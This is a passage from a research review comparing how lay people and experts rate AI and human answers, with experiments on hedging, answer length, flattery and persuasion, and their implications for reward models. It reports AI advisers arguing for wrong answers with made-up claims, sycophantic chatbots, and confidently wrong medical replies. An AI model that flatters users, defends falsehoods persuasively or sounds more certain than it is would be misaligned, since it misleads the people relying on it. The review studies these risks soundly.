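Patients with cancer were much more critical. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 reply to the same messages. Three other oncologists judged both sets of replies for accuracy, completeness and safety. Twenty patients in treatment for cancer rated how complete and trustworthy the replies were, without knowing their source.

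In the 1,893 consultations about treatment decisions, patients found 93.3% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy but only 50.7% of the chatbot's. The oncologists saw little difference in accuracy, judging 98.0% of the physicians' replies and 96.9% of the chatbot's to be fully accurate. They also found the chatbot more empathetic than the physicians, while patients found it much less so. This large gap between lay and expert ratings runs in the opposite direction from the one in the report's title, because the patients distrusted many replies that the oncologists judged fully accurate.

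The patients' distrust did not follow the chatbot's errors either. In the other 2,364 consultations, patients wanted an explanation of a symptom or a test result. The oncologists found errors in 7.6% of the chatbot's explanations and 4.9% of the physicians', a bigger difference than for treatment decisions (3.1% against 2.0%). Yet patients trusted the two sources almost equally, rating 77.6% of the chatbot's explanations and 77.5% of the physicians' as at least moderately trustworthy. Bai and colleagues report the difference in accuracy as significant only for treatment decisions, but a simple chi-square test on their counts of accurate and inaccurate replies gives stronger evidence of a difference for explanations (p of about 0.0002) than for decisions (p of about 0.03).

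Part of the reason may be that the chatbot lacked the patients' medical histories. Many of the messages came from existing patients, who left out their history because their doctor already knew it. If a cancer patient mentioned nausea, a physician would think of chemotherapy, while the chatbot might suggest a change of diet. Someone with cancer could find this advice useless without being able to call it false. The researchers also suspect that patients had trouble finding the important points in long replies. Each patient read more than 400 consultations, which may have made them less patient with long replies.

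He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, found a milder version of the same pattern. They put 30 common questions to GPT-4o and to three senior gastroenterologists. Five other gastroenterologists, who did not know the source of each answer, rated the two sets as about equally accurate (4.50 and 4.53 out of 5). Ten patients with the disease rated how understandable and helpful the answers were. The patients had no overall preference, but they scored the doctors' answers about treatment higher (4.54 against 4.21, p = 0.04).

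Patients' comments praised the doctors' answers for being brief and focused. The researchers add that ChatGPT's use of words such as "possibly" may have made it less convincing. If so, patients preferred the doctors' more confident wording on treatment, where the experts considered both sources equally accurate. The experts found two of ChatGPT's answers inappropriate, one on which foods to avoid and one on how often to have a colonoscopy. Both were about daily management, where patients rated ChatGPT and the doctors about the same. The study had ten patients and one barely significant result out of three categories, so it is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

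A third study seems to show that even a novice can recognise when a chatbot's answers are worse. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug information centre in Hanover. Three evaluators compared the centre's answers with those of GPT-3.5. The "beginner" preferred the centre's answer in 69 cases, the "advanced" evaluator in 68 and the "expert" in all 70.

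The beginner, however, was a medical resident with a year of experience in internal medicine and clinical toxicology. None of the evaluators were lay people, so the study cannot show whether patients would have made the same choices. But it shows that a physician needs little specialist experience to spot serious errors, such as ChatGPT describing tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

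The evaluators agreed much less about where the errors were. The beginner found false information in 32 of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Picking the better answer apparently took less knowledge than finding all the errors in the worse one. ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long, and the advanced evaluator considered their language just as good, but the evaluators seldom preferred them.

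The evaluators may also have been nearly unanimous because they recognized the AI answers and marked them down. They identified the AI answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, and all three had co-written the paper. Physicians in the HealthTap study marked AI answers down when they knew the source.

### When patients and physicians disagree about accuracy

In most of these studies, patients judged whether an answer was helpful and physicians judged whether it was correct. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked both groups about accuracy. Three physicians and three patients with inflammatory bowel disease compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions with those in a popular Chinese patient handbook that 55 specialists had helped write.

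The physicians rated the handbook's answers as more accurate, and the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate. When the researchers averaged all six raters' scores, the average hid this disagreement, with 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the handbook. A developer who pooled ratings from lay people and experts could lose the experts' information in the same way.

This result is statistically stronger for the patients (p < 0.001) than for the physicians (p = 0.02). The researchers treated another result with p = 0.03 as not significant because they had run several tests, and the physicians' result might not be significant after a strict correction either. Three patients are also too few to represent patients in general.

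All six evaluators also chose the answer they preferred for each question, and they picked ChatGPT's in 48.4% of 1,578 choices, which is not significantly different from half. Neither group's ratings of overall quality differed significantly between ChatGPT and the handbook. The handbook scored significantly higher than ChatGPT on the 20 questions whose handbook answers patients had helped to write.

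With newer models, patients and physicians have agreed more closely, at least about which model is best. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, collected 80 questions through German patient organisations. Twenty patients and five rheumatologists ranked answers from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google's AI search summary, without knowing which was which. Patients placed Gemini first 59% of the time and physicians 63%. Google came last in 55% and 57% of the rankings. (It gave no answer to eight questions, and the researchers automatically ranked it last on those.)

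Individual raters agreed very little. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, individual physicians scored 0.11 and individual patients between 0.07 and 0.20. Average ratings were more stable, as expected if much of the disagreement was random noise that cancels out over many ratings. Raters had few chances to make a shared error, since the physicians judged the answers from all four systems to be mostly correct.

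### Why some studies find a gap

The quality of the doctors' writing may explain part of the variation. Lay raters preferred AI, or rated it at least as highly, when the doctors had written their replies on public websites or in Stanford's records system. AI's advantage shrank or disappeared when it was compared with an edited handbook or a senior specialist's answer. The patients with cancer do not fit this pattern, because the oncologists' replies were also text messages, yet patients trusted them far more on treatment. In the other studies, lay raters seem to have rewarded a clear, complete answer from either source. That is a mistake only if the answer they prefer is less accurate, and on the German website it was usually more accurate.

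The gap also depends on whether researchers compare whole sources or single answers. Lay raters and clinicians mostly agreed that ChatGPT wrote better answers than forum doctors, and that Gemini did better than Google. They disagreed about which of a chatbot's answers were bad. Armbruster and colleagues' patients did not rate the flagged answers lower, and Shekar and colleagues' participants rated low-accuracy answers only slightly lower. Lay ratings may therefore be good enough to choose between two chatbots but too coarse to identify a chatbot's worst answers. A reward model has to identify those answers too, because it scores one answer at a time.

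The questions researchers asked also matter, because a patient who finds a flagged answer helpful may not disagree with a physician who finds it partly incorrect. Only Shekar and colleagues and Yan and colleagues asked lay raters about something close to correctness, and both found signs of a gap. None of these studies had lay people choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same medical question, with correctness established independently. They offer evidence that lay people miss errors and rate better and worse answers similarly, but not that they prefer wrong answers to right ones.

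Some patients may have been more suspicious of the chatbot than physicians were because they had the disease in question. In the HealthTap and Reddit studies, by contrast, members of the public imagined themselves in someone else's position. The patients marked chatbots down only on treatment, perhaps because they knew from experience what a useful answer about it looks like. Only 30 patients took part in the two studies that found this, all of them in China, and no one has given the same answers to both patients and healthy strangers to see whether the difference is real.

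## Lay and expert ratings in law, physics, finance, translation and writing

Outside programming and medicine, lay and expert ratings range from nearly identical on simple labelling tasks to opposite on literary writing. None of the studies in these fields shows that lay raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Most could not have shown it, because the researchers did not check which answers were right or did not offer raters a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

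### Crowds and experts before chatbots

In the 2000s, researchers who needed thousands of labelled examples to train language software began paying anonymous people online for them, because experts were slow and expensive. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested the quality of these labels on five tasks that already had expert labels. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each item.

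In one task, workers rated how much anger, fear or joy a news headline expressed. A single worker's ratings correlated 0.43 with the experts', compared with 0.58 for a single expert. Pooling the ratings of four workers was enough, on average, to match one expert, though for fear even ten workers fell slightly short. In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.

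Crowd workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. Their majority vote differed from the expert label in only one passage, where the experts had mislabeled the president of Egypt as a company executive.

Two years later, Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found a mistake that crowd workers seemed to share, so pooling their ratings would not remove it. They had Mechanical Turk workers rescore computer-written summaries that experts had scored for a 2009 research competition. Each summary condensed ten news articles into 100 words. Seven of the eight systems were competition entries, and the eighth was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, so it read smoothly but ignored the other nine.

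Experts and workers both gave the baseline their highest scores for language. But the experts ranked it sixth of eight for overall quality, at 3.64 out of 10, compared with 5.16 for their favourite. The workers ranked it first at 7.06, just ahead of the experts' favourite at 7.03.

Gillick and Liu's scores support a narrower conclusion than their claim that non-experts are unlikely to reproduce the experts' ranking. The workers ranked the seven systems other than the baseline in the same order as the experts, except that two neighbours with nearly equal scores (6.19 and 6.15) changed places. Two workers scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, but most of this noise averaged out over 44 topics. The workers' large error was on the baseline, the only system with unusually good prose and little content, which is the error a shared preference for fluency would produce.

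The workers ranked the baseline first, but its lead over the next three systems was not statistically significant. The experts had scored those three significantly higher than the baseline. The workers also had less to check against, because they saw two expert-written reference summaries instead of the ten articles. They did notice some of the problem, since the baseline came fourth when they scored content separately. A developer who had collected only overall scores would have missed this.

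In 2018, one group reported that bilingual crowd workers rated machine translations about as highly as a professional's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objects that the evidence supporting crowd ratings came from older, weaker systems and might not carry over to better ones.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations from the best systems in a 2020 competition. The translators worked in two language pairs and could see the whole document. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd. The professionals followed a detailed scheme for classifying errors, so their method may explain part of the difference. Still,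 a crowd that can rank poor translations may be unable to rank good ones, because their errors are harder to see.

### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from Reddit. Three specialist lawyers answered them, and so did GPT-4o. Each participant read nine answers from the lawyers and nine from GPT-4o, all to different questions, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

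Fifty people who did not know the source gave the chatbot's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The researchers repeated this with 78 new participants and found a smaller difference in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82). When another 50 people knew the source, the difference nearly disappeared (7.42 against 7.30), mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than the first group did.

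Length and simplicity do not explain the chatbot's advantage. Its answers averaged 124 words to the lawyers' 170, and they scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. The researchers suggest that participants may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while chatbots often sound too sure, but they did not measure how confident the answers sounded.

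The researchers did not check whether the advice was accurate, so the chatbot's higher ratings may have been deserved, but some of the published answers give reason to doubt it. One person wanted a coloured metal fence, and the council had refused permission. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it is within certain height limits, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The chatbot advised the person to comply with the council and did not mention this rule. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed the chatbot's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build. Participants saw only one of the two answers, so they had little chance of noticing what was missing.

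Lay people can also share a mistaken belief about the law, which could affect their ratings however an answer is written. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes research by Sommers and Furth-Matzkin on deceptive charges in contracts. Lay people overestimated how binding these charges were, and thought courts were more likely to enforce them than legal professionals did. A rater with this belief might mark down an answer that correctly tells a customer not to pay. Nobody appears to have tested this with ratings of answers.

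### Physics students and wrong explanations

Physics students did better. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) analysed ratings from 97 students, nearly all in their first or second year at university. The students saw three mechanics questions, each with four answers, and were told that ChatGPT had written all the answers. In fact, the researchers had written one correct answer to each question. The other three came from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and were wrong, incomplete or misleading. Because all the answers had the same label, the students' opinions of AI could not bias them towards any particular answer.

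The easiest question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster. Most of the students had seen the problem and its solution a few weeks earlier. They gave the correct answer 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy, while the three ChatGPT answers averaged about 2.1. For language, the ChatGPT answers averaged about 3.6, so the students could recognise that an answer was well written and still give it a low score for accuracy. One of the ChatGPT answers correctly named the solid cylinder but wrongly gave it the higher moment of inertia, which would make it harder to set spinning.

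The hardest question was why scraps of paper in a stirred glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom. Friction slows the water near the bottom of the glass, which creates a second current that carries the scraps inwards. One ChatGPT answer mentioned buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents", neither of which explains why the scraps move to the middle. The students rated its language as highly as the correct answer's, and its accuracy almost as highly.

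According to the paper's abstract, students rated this answer "just as good" as the correct one, but the results section shows that they rated the correct answer as more accurate (p = 0.01). On average, therefore, the students favoured the correct answer to all three questions, including the one that few of them could have answered themselves.

Knowledge of physics seems to have helped raters tell the correct answers from ChatGPT's. Before reading the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, those who expected more points saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and ChatGPT's, though the result for the second question was borderline (p = 0.05). There was no such relation on the hardest question. These estimates are a weak measure of knowledge, because students who know little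 may not realise it. Physicists at the university saw larger differences than the students did, but as few as three of them rated the answers to a question.

Students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its accuracy highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues take this as a sign that good writing raises perceived accuracy. An answer's accuracy could also raise its language rating, since that rating included comprehensibility and a correct explanation may be easier to follow.

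### Financial advisers that people could not tell apart

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied whole conversations instead of single answers. They analysed data from 60 people at a university, who each played an investor with particular needs, such as steady dividends. Participants discussed four stocks with an AI adviser running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, and then ranked the stocks. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how well it met the investor's needs. The researchers measured how closely participants' rankings matched the expert's, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

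In one experiment, 29 participants tried an adviser that used the information it had gathered about the investor's needs and another that did not. Agreement between their stock rankings and the expert's was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the other. With the personalised adviser, agreement was 0.48 when it had identified most of the investor's needs correctly and −0.23 when it had got them wrong, so participants in the second case tended to favour the less suitable stocks. Yet participants rated the two advisers similarly on six of seven scales, including trust and usefulness.

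In the other experiment, 31 participants compared a cheerful, extroverted adviser with a cautious, conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = 0.005), although their rankings matched the expert's less closely after using it (0.12 against 0.26). Seven participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the cautious one as less confident. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer words expressing uncertainty, and the researchers noticed that it overlooked serious drawbacks of the stocks.

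This looks like lay preference for confident but worse advice, but the evidence that the advice was worse is weak. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between 0.12 and 0.26. Rankings of only four stocks vary a lot by chance. If participants had ranked them at random, the difference between two averages of 31 rankings would have a standard error of about 0.15, about as large as the difference they found. A poor ranking could also mean that the participant misunderstood good advice, and the researchers did not have experts grade the advice itself.

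Lay people sometimes prefer an expert's style to a chatbot's. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults advice with the same facts, figures and recommendations in different styles. When the advice had no label, participants rated the structured style of a financial planner above the neutral, analytical style of an AI on eight of ten measures. They also considered the AI-style version more likely to mislead. The researchers did not test wrong advice, and they wrote the styles themselves, so real chatbots may sound different.

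### Emotional support and literary writing

In some fields, experts judge qualities that can't be checked against a reference book. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit in *What Users Cannot See*. They focused on endorsement, where a reply agrees with the user's view of what happened or who was to blame. Such a reply can feel supportive while strengthening a one-sided view.

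Two clinically trained annotators and 94 lay raters judged the replies. A majority of lay raters noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators marked. The lay raters rated replies written in the role of a friend and of a therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend's replies contained more endorsement.

A missed endorsement isn't necessarily a missed error, because the user may have been right about what happened. The annotators agreed only modestly with one another about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). The average lay rating agreed with the annotators' average at 0.41, although averaging inflates such figures. Two AI judges came closer to the annotators' average (0.63 and 0.65), much as automatic metrics had outperformed the crowd in translation.

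Disagreements about literary writing are about taste rather than factual error. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write short excerpts in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which one a human had written. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained in university creative writing programmes, and 516 were general readers with a college education.

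When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained readers preferred the AI excerpt for writing quality about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues report these preferences as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds and makes the preference look stronger than it was.

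By the formula in the first section, a reward model that matched the trained readers' choices would score the human excerpt about 1.0 higher than the AI excerpt, while one that matched the general readers' choices would score the AI excerpt about 0.3 higher. The general readers hardly agreed with one another (agreement of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers), but a reward model could still learn their slight average preference from enough choices.

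The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The trained readers had apparently objected to a particular style, including its clichés, and fine-tuning removed much of it. These readers had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own, so they may have shared a taste that writing programmes teach.

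### How the fields compare

The table includes one study each from programming and medicine for comparison.

| Field and study | Lay raters | Who set the standard | Size and direction of the gap | Finding shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Kabir and colleagues) | 12 programmers, mostly students | Researchers, using documentation and accepted answers | Missed 39% of wrong answers, but preferred the human answer 65% of the time | Missed errors |
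| Medicine (Shekar and colleagues) | 96 members of the public | Four physicians | Judged 87% of low-accuracy and 95% of high-accuracy AI answers valid | Similar scores, some missed errors |
| Simple language labels (Snow and colleagues) | Crowd workers, ten per item | Existing expert labels | Small: about four workers matched one expert on emotion | None |
| News summaries (Gillick and Liu) | Crowd workers, two per summary | Expert judges | Placed a fluent but thin summary first, where experts placed it sixth | Equal scores for a worse summary |
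| Translation (Freitag and colleagues) | Crowd workers | Professional translators | Substantially different ranking; professionals clearly preferred human translations | None tested directly |
| Law (Schneiders and colleagues) | 128 British adults who did not know the source | Nobody checked accuracy | Rated the chatbot 0.26 to 0.49 points above lawyers, out of 9 | None |
| Physics (Dahlkemper and colleagues) | 97 physics students | Researchers, with a check by physicists | Favoured the correct answer to every question, but by less than physicists did | Nearly equal scores for one poor answer |
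| Finance (Takayanagi and colleagues) | 60 people at a university | A financial expert's ranking of stocks | Rated better and worse advisers alike on most scales | Equal scores; weak evidence of preference for worse advice |
| Emotional support (Chi and colleagues) | 94 American adults | Two clinically trained annotators | Missed 40% of the endorsements that both annotators marked | Missed endorsements, which are not always errors |
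| Literary writing (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 516 general readers | 28 trained writers | Chose AI writing about 57% of the time, against 27% for trained writers | None, because this is a matter of taste |

The gaps were smallest where raters could check the answer against material in front of them or something they already knew. A worker who labels the word "president" can read the whole passage, and most of the physics students had already seen the solution to the cylinder problem. These questions were also narrow, with one accepted answer. By contrast, the workers who scored summaries had not read the ten articles, and few people know the planning rules for a fence. Programmers also judge code more reliably when they can test it.

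The labelling tasks, however, could not show whether good writing misleads workers, because they used headlines and short passages and none of the options was better written than another. The physics study is therefore better evidence that people who can check an answer will not be misled by a fluent but wrong one, but it had only three questions and relied on students' own estimates of their knowledge.

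## Experiments that change the wording of answers or the conditions of raters

Researchers cannot tell from a high rating why someone gave it, because the answers that lay people liked in the studies above were often clearer, fuller and more accurate than the alternatives at the same time. To find out which feature matters, experimenters change one and keep the answer's correctness fixed. They can also leave the answers alone and change the rater's situation, for example by revealing the right answer afterwards or paying for accuracy.

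In most of these experiments, participants decided whether to believe an AI's answer rather than choosing between two, so the results are mainly about errors they missed.

### Changing how sure an answer sounds

People rely on an answer much less when it begins by expressing doubt. In the trivia task of *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so each rate is rough. The task did not use real chatbot answers.

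*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on real AI answers. (A different Kim led the study of messages from Stanford patients.) The researchers chose eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer and took replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. For one group of participants, they replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of half the replies with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" and left the rest of each reply unchanged. They chose which replies to hedge at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether a reply was right.

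Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw no hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% vs. 63.9%). In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to fewer people accepting the AI's wrong answers, though many still did. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction that were not statistically significant.

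Accuracy also improved on the unhedged replies. In the group that saw first-person hedges, it was 75.7% on hedged replies and 73.6% on unhedged ones. Seeing a few hedges seems to have made people warier of the AI in general.

People were also less willing to use the AI again if it hedged in the first person (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges). If raters likewise mark down hedged answers, training a model on their ratings will discourage the wording that made people more accurate.

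Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers by telling five models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with those that the researchers found themselves. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, but they missed more in authoritative answers and fewer in cautious ones.

Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A reward model trained on the crowd's error reports from this comparison would therefore favour the ordinary answers, even though the researchers found more errors in them. But the researchers checked only a subset of the answers and excluded refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers.

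Hosking and colleagues also found that more assertive answers received higher overall quality scores (correlation 0.68). This does not show that tone raised the scores, because a model told to sound unfamiliar with a topic may write a less useful answer, as with the sloe gin recipe, and people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. It is often sensible, because people tend to speak more firmly about what they know, and those who are confidently wrong too often lose their listeners' trust. But it can also mislead. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone found that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to one whose forecasts were more moderate. With a chatbot, the heuristic works only if the model sounds more confident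 when it is more likely to be right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the wording of an explanation matches the model's confidence. Participants read a question and an AI's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and selected questions that these models answered correctly between 50% and 63% of the time.

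In a first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly drawn pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

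In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that said the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Their confidence in the answers fell with each step from "sure" to "not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the hedged explanations changed the argument as well as the tone. One question is about what two carts share after they collide and stick together. The answer, velocity, is correct, but a hedged explanation includes the worry that the carts might move in different directions. A reader could reasonably lose confidence because of the argument, not the tone. Kim and colleagues' experiment has less of this problem.

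Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves did not get more of them right when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. Recognising a doubtful answer may be enough for labelling, since a rater only has to score it lower.

### Changing length and ease of reading

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers without explanations least. But they scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

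In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer answers raised people's confidence without improving their judgment. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the model's answers about it. The researchers suggest that participants read superficially and used length as a cue. A rater who did the same could choose a long wrong answer over a short right one, although the study did not offer that choice.

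Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information *processing fluency*, and people sometimes mistake it for a sign that a statement is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often. The colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so the ease of reading must have affected their judgment.

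Processing fluency does not readily explain the effect of length, because a long explanation takes more effort to read than a short one. It better fits another result from Hosking and colleagues, who told models to use either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in both, but the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers, which implies that crowdworkers missed more errors in the simple ones. However, the models changed more than vocabulary, and the study did not measure how easily people read the answers.

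General impressions also affect judgments of fact. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge the facts independently of the question. Good prose or a helpful tone could likewise make an answer's facts seem sounder.

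### When people resist a confident or flattering AI

A more confident AI is not always more persuasive. In Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people judged whether written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were truthful. A fictitious AI lie detector, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time, gave a verdict and a confidence level for each account. Participants followed the more accurate detector more closely, but they departed further from verdicts given with more confidence, especially verdicts that the writer was lying. These departures either reduced accuracy or did not improve it.

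The researchers suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies, usually assume that others are honest, and dislike accusing anyone. The last two reasons would not apply to a question about C++ or gallstones. Part of the effect may come from the scale, because people have more room to depart from an extreme verdict than from a lukewarm one. The scale would not explain why people resisted accusations more. The experiment is good evidence that the confidence heuristic depends on what the AI is confident about, but weaker evidence about factual answers.

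People also resist some flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and giving money away. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then talked to a sycophantic AI, which tended to flatter them and support their view. It made 63% more arguments for their position than against it.

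Talking to this AI nonetheless brought the views of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, people's views converged less but did not diverge. People also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable.

These ratings matter for reward models because they show that lay people do not always give higher ratings to more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People could also discount confident wording once they learn how often a chatbot is confident and wrong, but they can learn this only if they find out when it was wrong.

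### Telling people when the AI was wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. They wrote 30 deliberately hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Students in a trial got only 47% right. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size.

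Participants answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" adviser did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" adviser always argued for the wrong one. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer.

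| Experiment | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback after each question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, most confident correct answer | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, most confident correct answer | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who received feedback relied less on an adviser that had misled them, but four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference when there was no feedback. Participants in the second experiment did suspect the unhelpful adviser, since they later said it had been wrong more often than the helpful one, but they still followed it.

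The 38% and 48% compare advisers with good and bad records, not right and wrong advice, because both advisers argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question of the third experiment. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), but both figures are high. Participants had answered this question correctly and were 95% confident on average, so the researchers expected fewer than 3% to switch by chance. In the first two experiments, where participants were unsure about the fifth question, the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance.

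Feedback also had a drawback. When a previously helpful adviser argued for a wrong answer, 67% of the participants who had seen its good record gave up their own correct answer.

Paid raters often label answers without learning whether they were right, so the experiments without feedback are closer to their situation. However, raters usually read a finished answer and do not argue with its author. In one version of the third experiment, the AI stated an answer without explanation, and 17% of participants switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A written answer with an explanation probably falls in between.

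Conversation persuaded people, but it also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the earlier questions of the third experiment, without feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI gave just an answer, they switched 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People apparently noticed that the arguments for wrong answers were worse.

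Participants' ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones depended on what they already believed. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave GPT an advantage of about 17 percentage points among participants who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point among those who had been 50% confident. This was mainly because participants who started with the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were. A lay rater on an unfamiliar subject is more like the unsure participants, who found right and wrong arguments about equally convincing.

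The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. They adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the shares were 78% and 63%. People may therefore be used to hearing falsehoods defended less well than a language model can defend them, although the difference between the two gaps (32 and 15 percentage points) was not statistically significant. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'.

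The adviser was more successful at persuading people in conversations where the first message included flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree.

### Saying "I don't know" and paying for accuracy

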